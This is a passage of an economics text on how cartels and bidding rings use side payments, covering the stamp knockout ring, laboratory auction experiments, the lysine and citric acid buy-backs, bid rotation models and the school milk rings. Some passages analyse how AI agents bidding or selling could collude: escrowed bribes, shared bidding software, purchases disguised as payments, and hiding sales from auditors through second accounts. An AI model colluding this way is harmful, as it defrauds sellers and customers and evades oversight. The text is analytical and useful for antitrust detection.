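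When the ring bought a lot, its members divided the difference between the auction price and their knockout bids in steps. The knockout winner kept half of each step, and the losing members who had bid at least as high as that step split the other half equally. At Sotheby's on 24 June 1997, the ring bought one lot for $6,750 after four members had bid for it in the knockout.

| Member | Knockout bid | Share of the step from $6,750 to $7,500 | Share of the step from $7,500 to $8,000 | Total received |
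|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | Pays $375.00 | Pays $250.00 | Pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | $187.50 | $250.00 | $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | $187.50 | None | $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | None | None | None |

Member A therefore paid $7,375 in total for stamps on which it had bid $9,000. J received nothing because its bid was below the auction price, so it would not have won even under competition. The members added up what they owed each other and settled every quarter.

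This rule encouraged members to bid too much in the knockout. If G had bid $8,600 instead of $8,000, it would have received another $300. But a higher bid risked winning, and G might then have had to buy the stamps for more than they were worth to it. Asker estimates that a typical member who valued a lot at $800 bid $877. The winning knockout bid was also the agent's limit in the real auction, so the ring sometimes paid more for stamps than they were worth to any of its members.

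The overbidding reduced the harm to sellers. Using the lots that interested exactly two ring members, Asker estimates that sellers lost an average of $27 to $37 on each lot the ring won. Taking the knockout bids at face value would have given an estimate of $74. Sellers were worse off in 27% of the ring's wins, and prices in those cases were 17% lower on average. In up to 19% of its wins, the ring pushed the price above the competitive level and the seller gained.

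Those losses are far smaller than in the two-bidder example, where the seller loses everything. The dealers still had to outbid collectors and dealers outside the ring, which limited how far prices could fall. In 623 of the 1,781 recorded cases, only one member wanted the lot, so the ring also had no competition among its members to suppress.

In theory, a ring at an English auction does not affect outsiders, because its representative bids as high as its strongest member would have bid alone. The stamp ring bid higher than that, so outsiders sometimes lost lots that they valued more than the ring did, or paid more for the lots they won. Asker estimates that outsiders' losses were at least as large as the sellers'.

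The ring gained about $26 per lot won, 72% of what an ideal cartel could have earned. Most of this went to three weaker bidders, who seldom placed the highest value on the stamps but collected payments when other members won. At least one had joined for the payments rather than for cheap stamps. Asker suggests that stronger members may have kept the weaker bidders in the ring for fear that they would otherwise report it to the authorities. A dealer outside the ring eventually reported it. Investigators then obtained faxes and written records that one member had kept, apparently because this member feared being cheated out of payments.

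### Voluntary payments in the laboratory

The stamp dealers worked together for years and could expel a member who did not pay. Agranov and Yariv tested whether payments also help strangers collude in a single auction where nothing forced the winner to pay the others.

They recruited 388 people at the University of California, Irvine. In each round, the computer paired two of them at random and gave each a private value between 0 and 100 cents for an imaginary item. Half the sessions used first-price auctions and half used second-price auctions. In each format, some participants had no contact before bidding, others could exchange messages, and a third group could exchange messages and, once they knew the result, send each other money. Each of the six combinations had 60 to 66 participants. Most sessions lasted ten rounds, and the results below come from the sixth round onwards, after participants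 had learned the game.

| | Average price, first-price (cents) | Sold for 2 cents or less | Average price, second-price (cents) | Sold for 2 cents or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 50.2 | Under 2% | 48.3 | Under 2% |
| Messages only | 36.5 | Under 14% | 28.3 | Under 23% |
| Messages and transfers | 8.7 | 71% | 8.0 | 79% |

These values are the same as in the two-bidder example apart from the scale, so competition should produce an average price of 33 cents. Without contact, the participants paid about 50 cents because they bid too high, as people usually do in such experiments. Messages alone accounted for a third of the total fall in price in first-price auctions and half in second-price auctions, and adding transfers accounted for the rest.

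When the price was 2 cents or less, winners sent a substantial payment in 85% of first-price auctions and 77% of second-price auctions. When the price was higher, they rarely paid. The most common payment was half the winner's surplus. In theory, transfers should have made no difference, because a winner who cares only about money has no reason to pay after the auction, and a bidder who expects no payment has no reason to bid low.

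Transfers also changed what participants wrote to each other. When they could only exchange messages, most pairs discussed nothing relevant to the auction. When they could also make transfers, participants stated a value 87% of the time, and about two-thirds of those statements were true. The bidder with the higher value then usually won at a price near zero, as in McAfee and McMillan's strong cartel, but without a knockout auction or any way to enforce the payment.

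Agranov and Yariv explain this with a norm of equal sharing. If both bidders expect to split the surplus in half, each wants it to be as large as possible, so each has an incentive to tell the truth and let the higher-value bidder win at a low price. A less equal norm would give bidders a reason to lie. If the winner kept 60%, for instance, a bidder would gain by claiming one and a half times its true value.

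The prospect of meeting again does not seem to explain the payments. In extra sessions where no two people met twice, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Winners also kept paying in the last round. Something similar happened at Raleigh-Durham Airport, where contractors agreed before bidding that one of them, A-A-A Electric, would win a job. The company paid the others after receiving its final payment for the work.

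### Binding offers and failed bribes

In *Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions*, Llorente-Saguer and Zultan made the payment binding but did not let the bidders talk to each other. One bidder, the proposer, could offer the other a sum to stay out of the auction. If the other accepted, the computer transferred the money and the proposer got the item at a price of zero. If not, both went on to bid. The 192 participants, in Bonn, each played 50 rounds. Half of them played without the option of making an offer, as a comparison group.

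Proposers offered similar amounts in first-price and second-price auctions, although theory predicted that they would make no offers in first-price auctions, and 42% of auctions ended in an accepted bribe. The seller's average revenue fell from 38.9 to 19.0 in first-price auctions and from 33.9 to 19.0 in second-price auctions.

Rejected bribes also affected bidding in first-price auctions. Bribes tended to succeed when the proposer had a high value and the other bidder a low one, so the auctions that still took place were mostly between weak proposers (average value about 41) and strong responders (average 62). A responder who expects a weak rival can bid less, and these responders did, sometimes bidding so little that they lost to a proposer with a lower value. The share of auctions won by the lower-value bidder rose from 10.9% without bribery to 18.4% after a failed bribe, and the average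 price fell from 38.9 to 33.0. In second-price auctions, where the best bid doesn't depend on the rival's value, prices after a failed bribe barely changed.

Binding bribes led to collusion less often than the voluntary transfers in California did. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the terms of the offers may be part of the reason. Proposers offered 35% of their value on average, well short of an equal split, and the other bidder could not make a counter-offer. Responders with values above 80 rejected 82% of the offers that would have left them better off. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan suggest that these responders may have given up money to avoid an unfair division.

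### From people to agents

Both experiments show that the option to pay can sharply reduce a seller's revenue in a single auction. They are weaker evidence about how often AI agents would collude, because the results depended on human attitudes to fairness. Two agents that cared only about their own profit would not make voluntary payments, so the transfers in the California experiment should not help them. But they would accept any binding bribe larger than their expected profit from bidding, including many that the participants in Bonn refused. Language models may have picked up a norm of equal sharing from human writing, but experiments on people can't show whether the models follow it when bidding. These experiments also can't show what happens when learning algorithms pay rivals to bid low without exchanging messages.

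Agents may also have better tools than the participants did. Agranov and Yariv deliberately gave people a weak form of payment and suspect that stronger forms would lead to more collusion. Agents could place money in escrow before an auction, to be released to a rival only if the rival stayed out. Software could also collect the knockout bids and bid for the ring, as the taxi driver did, and work out what the members owe each other. If the agents let that software bid for all of them, they would no longer need to trust each other to hold back in a first-price auction.

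Both experiments used only two bidders and small stakes, and nobody risked a fine. They were also designed to keep bidders from building a relationship with a particular partner, whereas agents that bid for advertising space or electricity may meet the same rivals thousands of times. Agranov and Yariv ran a few extra sessions in which the same pairs played repeatedly and could exchange messages but not money. In those sessions, the price was 2 cents or less in 45% of first-price auctions and 69% of second-price auctions, partly because some pairs took turns winning.

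## The lysine and citric acid cartels: payments made as ordinary purchases

The New York stamp dealers paid each other in money and kept records, which investigators later obtained. In the 1990s, manufacturers in two cartels made side payments by buying product from other members of their own cartel. One cartel made citric acid, an ingredient in soft drinks and detergents, and the other made lysine, an animal feed additive. The American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) belonged to both.

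Most customers of the lysine and citric acid cartels were companies that negotiated prices in private. A member could give a customer a secret discount, and the others might notice only that their own orders had fallen. So besides agreeing on prices, both cartels gave each member a sales quota and had members report their sales every month. A member that sold more than its quota had to buy product from members that had sold less than theirs.

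### Quotas and buy-backs

| Citric acid producer | Share of the members' sales | Lysine producer | Quota for 1994 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarmann & Reimer | 32.0% | Ajinomoto | 84,000 |
| ADM | 26.3% | ADM | 67,000, plus part of market growth |
| Jungbunzlauer | 23.0% | Kyowa | 46,000 |
| Hoffmann-La Roche | 13.7% | Sewon | 34,000 or 37,000 (disputed) |
| Cerestar | 5.0% | Cheil | 17,000 |

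Four producers founded the citric acid cartel in Basel in March 1991, and Cerestar joined the following year. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002), members reported their sales by the seventh of each month to the office of a Hoffmann-La Roche executive, which passed the figures on by telephone. The European price rose by 40% in 14 months.

By November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was far over its quota and ADM far under, so Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. It was reluctant, and at a meeting in Jerusalem in May 1992 the cartel's chairman warned that refusing would destroy the trust the agreement depended on. Haarmann & Reimer made most of the purchase later that year, and by ADM's count the total eventually reached almost 7,200 tons.

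Haarmann & Reimer later argued that the purchases were less than 2% of its average annual sales. The European Commission replied that they still mattered, because every cartel member knew it would lose whatever it gained by overselling. The producers also swapped citric acid for legitimate reasons, so a purchase from a rival was not unusual.

A purchase can act as a payment. Suppose the cartel price is 2.70 German marks per kilogram, as it was in late 1991, and production costs each company 1.70 (an invented figure). ADM earns 1.00 on each kilogram it sells to Haarmann & Reimer. Haarmann & Reimer can resell that kilogram and produce one less itself, so it spends 2.70 to save 1.70 and loses 1.00. A purchase of 7,000 tons therefore transfers 7 million marks to ADM. No value is lost in the transfer, unlike a payment in computing time that the recipient values at 60 cents on the dollar.

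The real prices of these purchases are unknown. In another cartel, which sold organic peroxides, the price was supposed to make up for the seller's lost profit under the written agreement (Harrington, 2006, *How Do Cartels Operate?*). Paying in goods can also cause disputes that paying in money would not. For example, Jungbunzlauer rejected most of a 900-ton consignment from Cerestar, claiming that the quality was poor.

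### The lysine cartel

The lysine producers first tried to fix prices without quotas. The price reached 98 cents a pound after November 1992 but had fallen back to 68 cents by March 1993. The producers agreed on quotas at the end of 1993, and Harrington judges that collusion was highly effective from then on. The quotas were introduced with monthly reports and buy-backs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the buy-backs.

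ADM brought the buy-back rule to the lysine cartel from the citric acid cartel. Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto collected the sales figures and prepared a "scorecard" for the group. Members tried to stay close to their quotas so that nobody would have to buy anything. When ADM fell behind, for example, the others slowed their sales until it caught up.

The rule worked less well with Sewon. The European Commission found that in May 1994 Ajinomoto told Sewon it was selling too much and would have to buy the excess from the others at the end of the year. Sewon replied that its quota was 37,000 tons, not 34,000. It later demanded 50,000 tons for 1995, and ADM threatened to push the price down to $1.30 a kilogram if Sewon persisted. A member that would not accept its quota had little reason to pay for exceeding it, so the others had to threaten a price war instead.

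Some members also lied about their sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, about 4% of its 1994 quota, from the cartel's auditors. An internal memo gave instructions to hide 1,000 tons in its Thai business. Cheil told the Commission that it had always understated its sales.

### Open fines in the steel industry

European steelmakers had used a similar system decades earlier, but with payments in money. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar Territory each had a share of production. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 per missing ton. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) notes that the agreement did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay.

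### Why a price war may not be enough

A price war hurts every cartel member, including those that kept to the agreement. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that the threat of a price war can fail completely when firms see each other's sales but not their prices. In the model, the same number of customers buy in every period, whatever the price, and each firm's share depends partly on its price and partly on chance.

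Take two firms and two customers. At equal prices, each customer is equally likely to choose either firm. Suppose the firms start a price war whenever one of them gets both customers. Firm 1 now secretly cuts its price a little, so that each customer chooses it with probability 1/2 + ε. The chance of a price war becomes

(1/2 + ε)² + (1/2 − ε)² = 1/2 + 2ε².

If ε is 0.01, firm 1's expected sales rise by 2%, but the chance of a price war rises only from 50% to 50.02%. The price cut makes firm 1 more likely to get both customers and firm 2 less likely to, and for very small cuts these effects cancel out. Each firm therefore gains by cutting its price slightly, until the price has fallen to the competitive level.

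Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that, for any number of firms and customers, no price above the competitive level can last if the punishment treats all firms alike, however patient they are. In the incentive constraint for the two unequal agents, A and B, cheating always ended the collusion. Here, a small price cut barely changes the chance of punishment.

### The assumptions about demand

The proof requires that total demand does not depend on price. If it depends on price only slightly, firms can sustain prices only slightly above the competitive level. Harrington and Skrzypacz defend the assumption by arguing that lysine and citric acid make up a tiny part of their buyers' costs. This argument is only partly convincing for citric acid, because detergent makers used over 23% of the citric acid consumed in Western Europe, and the European Commission describes their demand as highly sensitive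 to price.

Customers could also switch to Chinese producers, which were not in the cartel, and payments among the members could not prevent this. The members' share of world sales fell from about 70% in 1991 to 52% in 1994. Members increasingly accused Jungbunzlauer of undercutting the agreed prices, and the cartel broke down in May 1995.

The proof also requires each firm's sales to respond smoothly to small price differences. If every customer goes to the cheapest seller, a firm that undercuts its partners takes the whole market, and they can infer that it cut its price. With two sellers and five such customers, who choose at random when prices are equal, the threat of a price war can sustain collusion at any discount factor above about 0.53. Shopping agents that always pick the lowest price could therefore make side payments less necessary for colluding sellers.

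### How the payment works like a tax

Payments can succeed where a price war fails because they treat firms that sold too much differently from firms that sold too little. In the 2007 model, each firm pays an amount z for every unit it sells, and the other firms share the money equally. With n firms, one that wins a sale from a rival pays z and also gives up the z/(n − 1) it would have received if the rival had made the sale. If a unit costs c to produce, the firm's effective cost of selling it is

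c + nz/(n − 1).

Each firm then sets its own best price given this higher cost. Suppose two firms have a unit cost of 1.00 and would charge 1.50 under competition. A payment of 0.50 per unit raises their effective cost to 1.50. If they add the same margin of 0.50, the price rises to 2.00. Unlike a tax, these payments stay within the group and cancel out on average.

The scheme is equivalent to a buy-back rule with equal quotas. If the market buys m units in total and a firm sells q of them, its payments minus its receipts are

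zq − z(m − q)/(n − 1) = [nz/(n − 1)] × (q − m/n).

A firm that sells its equal share, m/n, makes no net payment. If the two firms sell 60 and 40 units, the first pays 15 and receives 10, so its net payment is 5, or 0.50 for each of the 10 units above its equal share.

With such payments, a firm no longer gains by undercutting its partners and does not need to know what they charge. At a lysine meeting in March 1994, an ADM executive said that if ADM could be sure of selling its 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." ADM reported sales of 68,334 tons for 1994.

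Like agent A, a patient firm pays what it owes, because refusing would end the collusion. If payments are too risky, very patient firms can instead shift future sales toward whichever firm sold less than its share, at a small loss of efficiency. Collusion in this model therefore depends on treating over-sellers and under-sellers differently, which does not always require a payment.

### What keeps the reports truthful

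The 2007 model assumes that firms can see each other's sales. In the 2011 model, Harrington and Skrzypacz drop this assumption and let total demand vary unpredictably, although it still does not depend on price. Each period has four stages:

1. **Price:** Each firm sets a price that the others cannot see.
2. **Sales:** Each firm learns how much it has sold, but not how much the others have.
3. **Report:** All firms announce their sales at the same time, and any of them can lie.
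4. **Transfer:** Each firm pays z for every unit it reported, and the others share the money. Everyone can see the payments.

A firm can now save z by leaving one unit out of its report. If everyone knows total demand, this is easy to deter, because the reports no longer add up to that total. The firms can't tell who lied, but they can agree to end the collusion whenever the total is wrong.

The citric acid producers could check the figures they gave each other only against their trade association's totals for industry sales, which Swiss accountants audited. The 2011 paper describes the accountants as checking the members' reports, but the European Commission found that nobody independently audited the figures members gave each other.

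When total demand is unknown, Harrington and Skrzypacz use the risk of a breakdown to deter lying. After each round of payments, a random draw decides whether the collusion continues or ends for good. The chance that it ends rises as the reported total falls. That chance also jumps if the total exceeds the largest possible demand, which deters firms from reporting too much.

Suppose the two firms in the previous example face total demand that is equally likely to be any whole number from 80 to 120, and that their discount factor is 0.99. The collusive price is 0.50 higher than the competitive one, so each firm gains 25 per period on average. To deter lying, each unit missing from the total must raise the chance of a breakdown by about 0.0126 percentage points. The prospect of continued collusion is worth 2,000 to each firm. Leaving out one unit therefore costs a firm 0.99 × 2,000 × 0.000126,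 or about 0.25, which equals what it saves in payments.

Honest firms also run this risk whenever demand is below 120. Because they cannot verify each other's sales, their collusion breaks down in about one period in 400, which reduces its value to each firm from 2,500 to 2,000.

If demand is too unpredictable, the scheme fails because breakdowns become too frequent. When the competitive price is cost plus a fixed margin and all levels of demand are equally likely, a scheme with n firms works only if the highest level of demand is less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest. This limit is about 1.67 for five firms, the number in each cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many commodity markets would meet such a condition, because only unexpected changes in demand count.

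The random draw is the least realistic part of the model. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that cartels discussed when they would break up, and they assume that members understood that implausible reports or missed payments could end the cartel. The lysine producers' reports were also less truthful than the model predicts, although the cartel still kept prices up despite the lies.

### What changes when agents can read each other's prices

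An AI agent could make the same kind of payment by buying something it needs from a rival at a normal price. An auditor might detect payment for a worthless forecast by asking what the buyer had done with it. The same question would have found nothing odd about Haarmann & Reimer's purchases of citric acid, which it could use or resell. The timing would be more revealing, because each purchase followed a period in which the buyer had sold more than its agreed share.

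Agents that sell at posted prices may have less need for these payments, because they can see a rival's price cut and respond at once instead of inferring it from their own sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that in models where firms can see each other's prices, patient firms can keep prices high, and the remaining difficulty is directing customers to the firm with the lowest costs. Payments could still help with that, or with sharing uneven gains.

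Customers may pay less than the posted price, because agents can negotiate privately or send coupons to selected buyers. Sellers can also cheat without lowering the price. Harrington describes how Showa Denko, a member of a graphite electrode cartel, introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the price of the 28-inch model, then withdrew it when the other members objected. Members of an industrial gas cartel agreed on minimum transport charges, since free delivery would have worked like a discount. A payment based on sales discourages all these tactics, because a seller owes the payment no matter how it won the customer.

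Agents could also make their sales reports more reliable by giving each other access to their order records. If the firms in the example could verify each other's sales this way, they would no longer need the risk of a breakdown, which costs them a fifth of their gain. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out, however, that a firm can prove it made a sale but not that it made no others. An agent could take some orders through a second account or wallet, much as Ajinomoto hid lysine in Thailand.

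## What cartels did when they could not pay each other

In a single auction, a cartel that cannot make side payments (a weak cartel) can do no better than choose its winner at random. Bidders who meet again can compensate each other with future business, by agreeing that today's winner will stand back in later auctions. Such promises can replace much of what side payments do, though how much depends on how often the members meet, what they can observe and how their costs or values change.

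### Taking turns

In a repeated version of the earlier auction example, the same two bidders meet in a long series of auctions with a reserve price of zero. Their values are drawn anew for each auction and, as before, are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bidders could pay each other, the one with the higher value would always win, and their joint surplus would average 2/3 per auction.

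If they instead take turns, their joint surplus is 1/2, the same as when a weak cartel draws lots and a quarter less than a ring could earn with side payments.

The bidders must also be patient enough to wait. The hardest case is a bidder who values the item at 1 when it is the other's turn. It could win by bidding a trivial amount and gain 1, but the two would then compete in every later auction, where each expects 1/6. If it waits, it wins an item worth 1/2 on average in the next auction and in every second auction after that. Waiting is better when

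δ/[2(1 − δ²)] ≥ 1 + δ/[6(1 − δ)],

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.91. For bidders who meet once a year, that corresponds to an interest rate of about 9%. Agents that bid against each other every day would meet the condition at almost any interest rate, provided they expect to keep meeting.

### Making a high claim costly

When two bidders strictly take turns winning, the item can go to the one who wants it less. They could ask each other how much they want it, but both would exaggerate unless a high claim put them at a disadvantage later. Vergote's *Collusion in repeated auctions* proposes a simple scheme in which a bidder who makes a high claim gives up some future business.

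At any time, one of the two bidders has priority. Both announce their values before the auction. With probability 1/3 the bidder with the higher claim gets the item, and with probability 2/3 the bidder with priority gets it, whatever the claims. The claims also affect who has priority next time. For very patient bidders with the values in our example, the chance that bidder 1 goes without priority in the next auction is

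(1 + v₁² − v₂²)/2,

where v₁ and v₂ are the two claims. If the claims are 0.9 and 0.6, this chance is 72.5%.

Under these rules, a bidder does best by claiming its true value. Priority decides the outcome two-thirds of the time and then brings an item worth 1/2 on average, so priority is worth 1/3. A bidder with value v that claims r wins the contest of claims with probability r, which adds vr/3 to its expected gain today. The claim also raises its chance of going without priority by r²/2, which lowers its expected gain in the next auction by r²/6. The difference, vr/3 − r²/6, is largest at r = v. The knockout auction worked in much the same way, except that a member who offered more risked owing more money.

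The joint surplus is now 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9, or about 0.56. Vergote proves that for a broad class of value distributions, the scheme closes a third of the gap between taking turns and full efficiency as bidders become very patient. It cannot close more because the whole debt falls due in the next auction. Priority has to be valuable enough to discourage lying, which means overriding the bidders' claims most of the time, even though those claims are true.

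### Letting the debt last longer

Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, spreads the repayment over several auctions. A go-between, which could be a piece of software, collects the two bidders' reports and instructs them how to bid:

1. In normal times, the bidder with the higher reported value bids the reserve price and the other stays out.
2. After each auction, a random draw decides whether the winner enters a penalty phase. The chance rises with the value it reported.
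3. During a penalty phase, the other bidder gets every item that it values above the reserve price. The penalised bidder can buy only what its rival does not want.
4. After a fixed number of auctions, normal times return.

If either bidder disobeys an instruction, both compete from then on. In the uniform example, the scheme earns 88.6% of what a ring could earn if its members paid each other, but the bidders need a discount factor of at least 0.95.

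| Arrangement between two bidders | Joint surplus per auction | Share of the surplus with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.33 | 50% |
| Taking turns or drawing lots | 0.50 | 75% |
| Vergote's priority scheme | 0.56 | 83% |
| Aoyagi's penalty phases | 0.59 | 89% |
| Knockout with payments | 0.67 | 100% |

The bidders lose the remaining 11% during the penalty phases, when the one with the lower value sometimes gets the item. The loss shrinks if the seller sets a higher reserve price, because the two bidders then want the same item less often. With a reserve of 0.5, drawing lots captures 90% of the possible collusive surplus and Aoyagi's scheme captures 95%. The loss also nearly disappears when both bidders value each item almost equally, because it hardly matters who wins.

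Aoyagi assumes that the seller never reacts. A real seller might raise the reserve price after seeing bidders take turns winning at the minimum, a case Aoyagi leaves for later work. The scheme also relies on bidders' values changing from one auction to the next. If one bidder always valued the items more, rotation would only send some of them to bidders who valued them less.

### Colluding without messages

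A ban on communication might not stop such a scheme, because bidders can signal through their bids. In another version of Aoyagi's model, the seller runs first-price auctions and publishes the winner's name and bid. The bidders keep their bids within a narrow band just above the reserve price, and a bidder with a higher value bids slightly more. The winning bid reveals how much the winner valued the item, and the ring uses that to set the chance of a penalty phase. When each bidder knows its own value, the band can be so narrow that bidders pay almost nothing extra to signal.

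*Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004) studies bidders who do not communicate explicitly and observe only limited information about each auction. It shows that they can do better than simple rotation but can't capture the whole surplus. The shortfall shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and large cartels can come close to full efficiency, even though adding firms usually makes collusion harder. *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) constructs a scheme for two bidders that beats rotation without communication, payments or a shared random draw.

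All these schemes need some way to tell who is owed a turn. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* considers bidders who learn who won each past auction but not what anyone bid. These bidders cannot collude at all unless their strategies use the winners' names. With such strategies, sufficiently patient bidders can overcome the limits of not being able to communicate.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can find such arrangements on their own. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran repeated ascending auctions of several items in which bidders could not communicate. Bidders often kept prices low, which could require them to signal, split the items or take turns, depending on the setting.

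### Favours that cost nothing

Turn-taking wastes surplus when it gives an item to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does. Firms can avoid this waste if they sometimes have exactly the same costs, because their total profit is then the same whichever of them sells.

Suppose two firms sell to buyers who take one unit per period and pay up to 10 for it. Each period, each firm's cost is either 2 or 4 with equal probability, and only that firm knows its cost. The firms' joint profit averages 7.5 if the lower-cost firm always serves the whole market and 7 if they always split the market equally.

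The firms earn the higher amount only if they report their costs truthfully. A firm with a cost of 4 gains 3 by claiming a cost of 2, because the lie raises its market share from nothing to half when its rival's cost is low, and from half to all when its rival's cost is high. A firm whose cost is 2 gains 4 by saying so. Every claim of a low cost must therefore reduce the firm's future profit by between 3 and 4.

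The firm that is owed a favour can collect this debt without lowering the firms' combined profit in periods when both report the same cost. The firm in debt then gives up its half of the market, so it loses 3 or 4 and its rival gains the same amount. Such ties occur in half of all periods, so the wait is seldom long.

Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, prove that firms can use market-share favours of this kind to earn as much as they could if they knew each other's costs, so paying each other money would not raise their profits. The result requires a discount factor above some critical value below 1, a limited set of possible cost levels, and prices that every firm can see.

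If costs can take any value in a range, exact ties never happen, and every favour sends some business to a less efficient firm. This is why Aoyagi's two bidders fall short of full efficiency while Athey and Bagwell's firms reach it. Real firms probably lie between these cases, because their costs are rarely identical but may be close enough that a favour adds little to total costs.

### Lasting advantages and hidden names

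Favours work less well when one firm's costs stay lower for years. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) describes a simple scheme that gives the lower-cost firm a large market share in odd periods and a reduced share in even periods. The firm that takes over in even periods has average costs if costs change quickly, but is likely to have high costs if they change slowly.

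When costs never change, the best arrangement for patient firms is often for all of them to charge the highest price buyers will accept and share the market equally. Athey and Bagwell prove this for a common class of cost distributions. The firms then give up the savings from letting only the lowest-cost firm produce. Side payments would be most useful here, because that firm could pay the others to produce nothing.

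Withholding the sellers' names can have a similar effect. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) analyse schemes in which any punishment falls on all firms alike. Firms are limited to such schemes when they can see the prices others charged but not who charged them, as in a procurement auction with more than two bidders where the buyer announces the winning bid but not the winner. Firms then cannot owe each other favours, and in a wide range of settings, patient firms do best by charging one fixed price whatever their costs.

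Secrecy about names would therefore make the ring less efficient without helping its customers, who would still pay the highest price they will accept. Customers would benefit only if the firms were too impatient to maintain the fixed price. Athey and colleagues find that low-cost firms then have to charge less, because they would otherwise be tempted to undercut the others.

### School milk in Florida and Texas

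Two groups of dairies in the United States had almost identical markets but divided them in different ways. Every year, school boards invited sealed bids to supply school milk and gave each contract to the lowest bidder. Every bidder had to sign a statement that it had not colluded and would neither give nor receive side payments. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compares the bids in Florida with those in the Dallas–Fort Worth area of Texas between 1980 and 1991. Prosecutors accused ten dairies in Florida and seven in Texas of rigging bids, and all pleaded guilty.

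The school milk market suited collusion. Milk is a standard product, schools bought about the same amount whatever the price, and a few dairies won most contracts. School boards opened the bids in public and named every bidder, so a ring could spot a cheat the same day. They also held their auctions at different times between April and July, which let the ring punish the cheat within weeks.

According to one indictment, the Florida dairies compensated a member for submitting bids that were meant to lose. A trade journal reported allegations that the dairies had a statewide market for trading contracts. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas.

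| | Florida | Dallas–Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per year, on average | 239 | 136 |
| Contracts that went to the previous year's supplier | 41% | 79% |
| Variation in members' shares of contracts | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Variation in members' shares of revenue | 1.75 | 0.30 |

The last two rows show how far each dairy's market share was from its average each year, on a logarithmic scale. One Florida dairy won 33% of the contracts in 1982, 1% in 1983 and 19% in 1984. Shares in Texas usually changed by only a few percentage points a year.

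One would expect this pattern if only the Florida ring used payments. A ring that uses payments can give each contract to the cheapest supplier and compensate members that have a bad year. A ring that doesn't has to keep every member satisfied by giving it enough contracts each year. In Pesendorfer's model, when there are many contracts, the number each member wins varies at least 2 − 1/n times as much with payments as without them, where n is the number of members. For rings of this size, that minimum is a little under 2.

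The variance of contract shares in Florida was almost nine times that in Texas, far more than this minimum. Pesendorfer therefore checked other explanations:

- **Little competition in Texas:** Stable shares might reflect dairies that each served a separate area. But an average Texas county had almost six different bidders over the period, and about four of them won at least one contract there.
- **Good and bad years in Florida:** A dairy's costs might have risen or fallen everywhere at once. Pesendorfer found no significant link between a dairy's wins in one county and its wins in others in the same year.
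- **Fewer contracts in Florida:** School boards there combined many small contracts during the 1980s. The difference between the states remained when Pesendorfer compared the same school districts over time.

The evidence that payments caused the difference is fairly strong, but it comes from only two rings. The Texas dairies may also have had fewer reasons to move contracts around. Their plants averaged 67 miles from the districts they supplied, compared with 16 miles in Florida, so the nearest dairy may have had a larger cost advantage. However, the two distances are measured slightly differently.

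A supplier that keeps winning the same contract may be colluding, or it may have the lowest costs. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were very close. A cost advantage should not decide who wins these auctions, so a systematic tendency for the incumbent to win them suggests collusion.

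### What the Texas dairies lost without payments

A ring with many contracts to share can do almost as well without side payments. Pesendorfer describes a method in which each member ranks all the contracts from most to least wanted. Each contract goes to the member that ranked it highest, and a random draw settles any ties.

With two firms and two contracts, for instance, each firm gets the contract it prefers if their first choices differ. If both prefer the same one, a coin toss decides each contract. Neither gains by lying, because a firm can move one contract up its list only by moving the other down. By contrast, a bidder that states its value for a single item can exaggerate freely.

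Suppose each firm's cost for each contract is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays at most 1. With m contracts, the method earns the two firms an average joint profit of

2/3 − 1/(6m)

per contract. If they could pay each other, they would earn 2/3.

| Number of contracts | Joint profit per contract | Loss compared with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.583 | 12.5% |
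| 10 | 0.650 | 2.5% |
| 136 | 0.665 | 0.2% |

At the scale of the Texas milk market, the loss is negligible. A ring might well accept it to avoid making payments, which leave records and so add to the risk of prosecution. Agents that bid for thousands of advertising slots would lose even less if they ranked the slots in this way.

This calculation depends on costs that vary independently from one contract to the next. If a firm has the same cost for every contract, the ring cannot learn from its ranking which firm is cheaper and must again choose at random. Although the ranking method solves the problem of honesty, a member could still outbid the firm that the ring had chosen, so the ring would need the threat of future competition to deter this.

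Nobody knows how much the Texas dairies lost by not paying each other. Pesendorfer had no data on their costs and doesn't know how they shared out contracts. When a dairy in the ring lost a district, another member won it 72% of the time, and the loser usually gained a different district in the same year. In 1985, for example, one dairy gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one. These swaps may have moved contracts to cheaper suppliers, but 79% of all contracts stayed with the same supplier, so the ring may have missed other savings.

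Bids from dairies outside the rings provide an indirect test of whether the rings chose their bidders efficiently. If a ring chooses its lowest-cost member for each contract, that member should on average have lower costs than an outsider and bid lower. If the ring chooses at random from dairies that are otherwise like the outsiders, there should be no difference. In both states, the rings' serious bids were lower than the outsiders' bids, after allowing for differences between contracts. This is consistent with both rings choosing efficiently, but the dairies in the rings may have had lower costs to begin with.

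Pesendorfer advises buyers who suspect collusion to combine their purchases into one large contract. A ring that can't make payments then has no way to divide the work fairly, and each member has more to gain by cheating. Paying the losing members would let a ring share the profit from a single contract, though members would still be tempted to cheat.

### Payments to delay generic drugs

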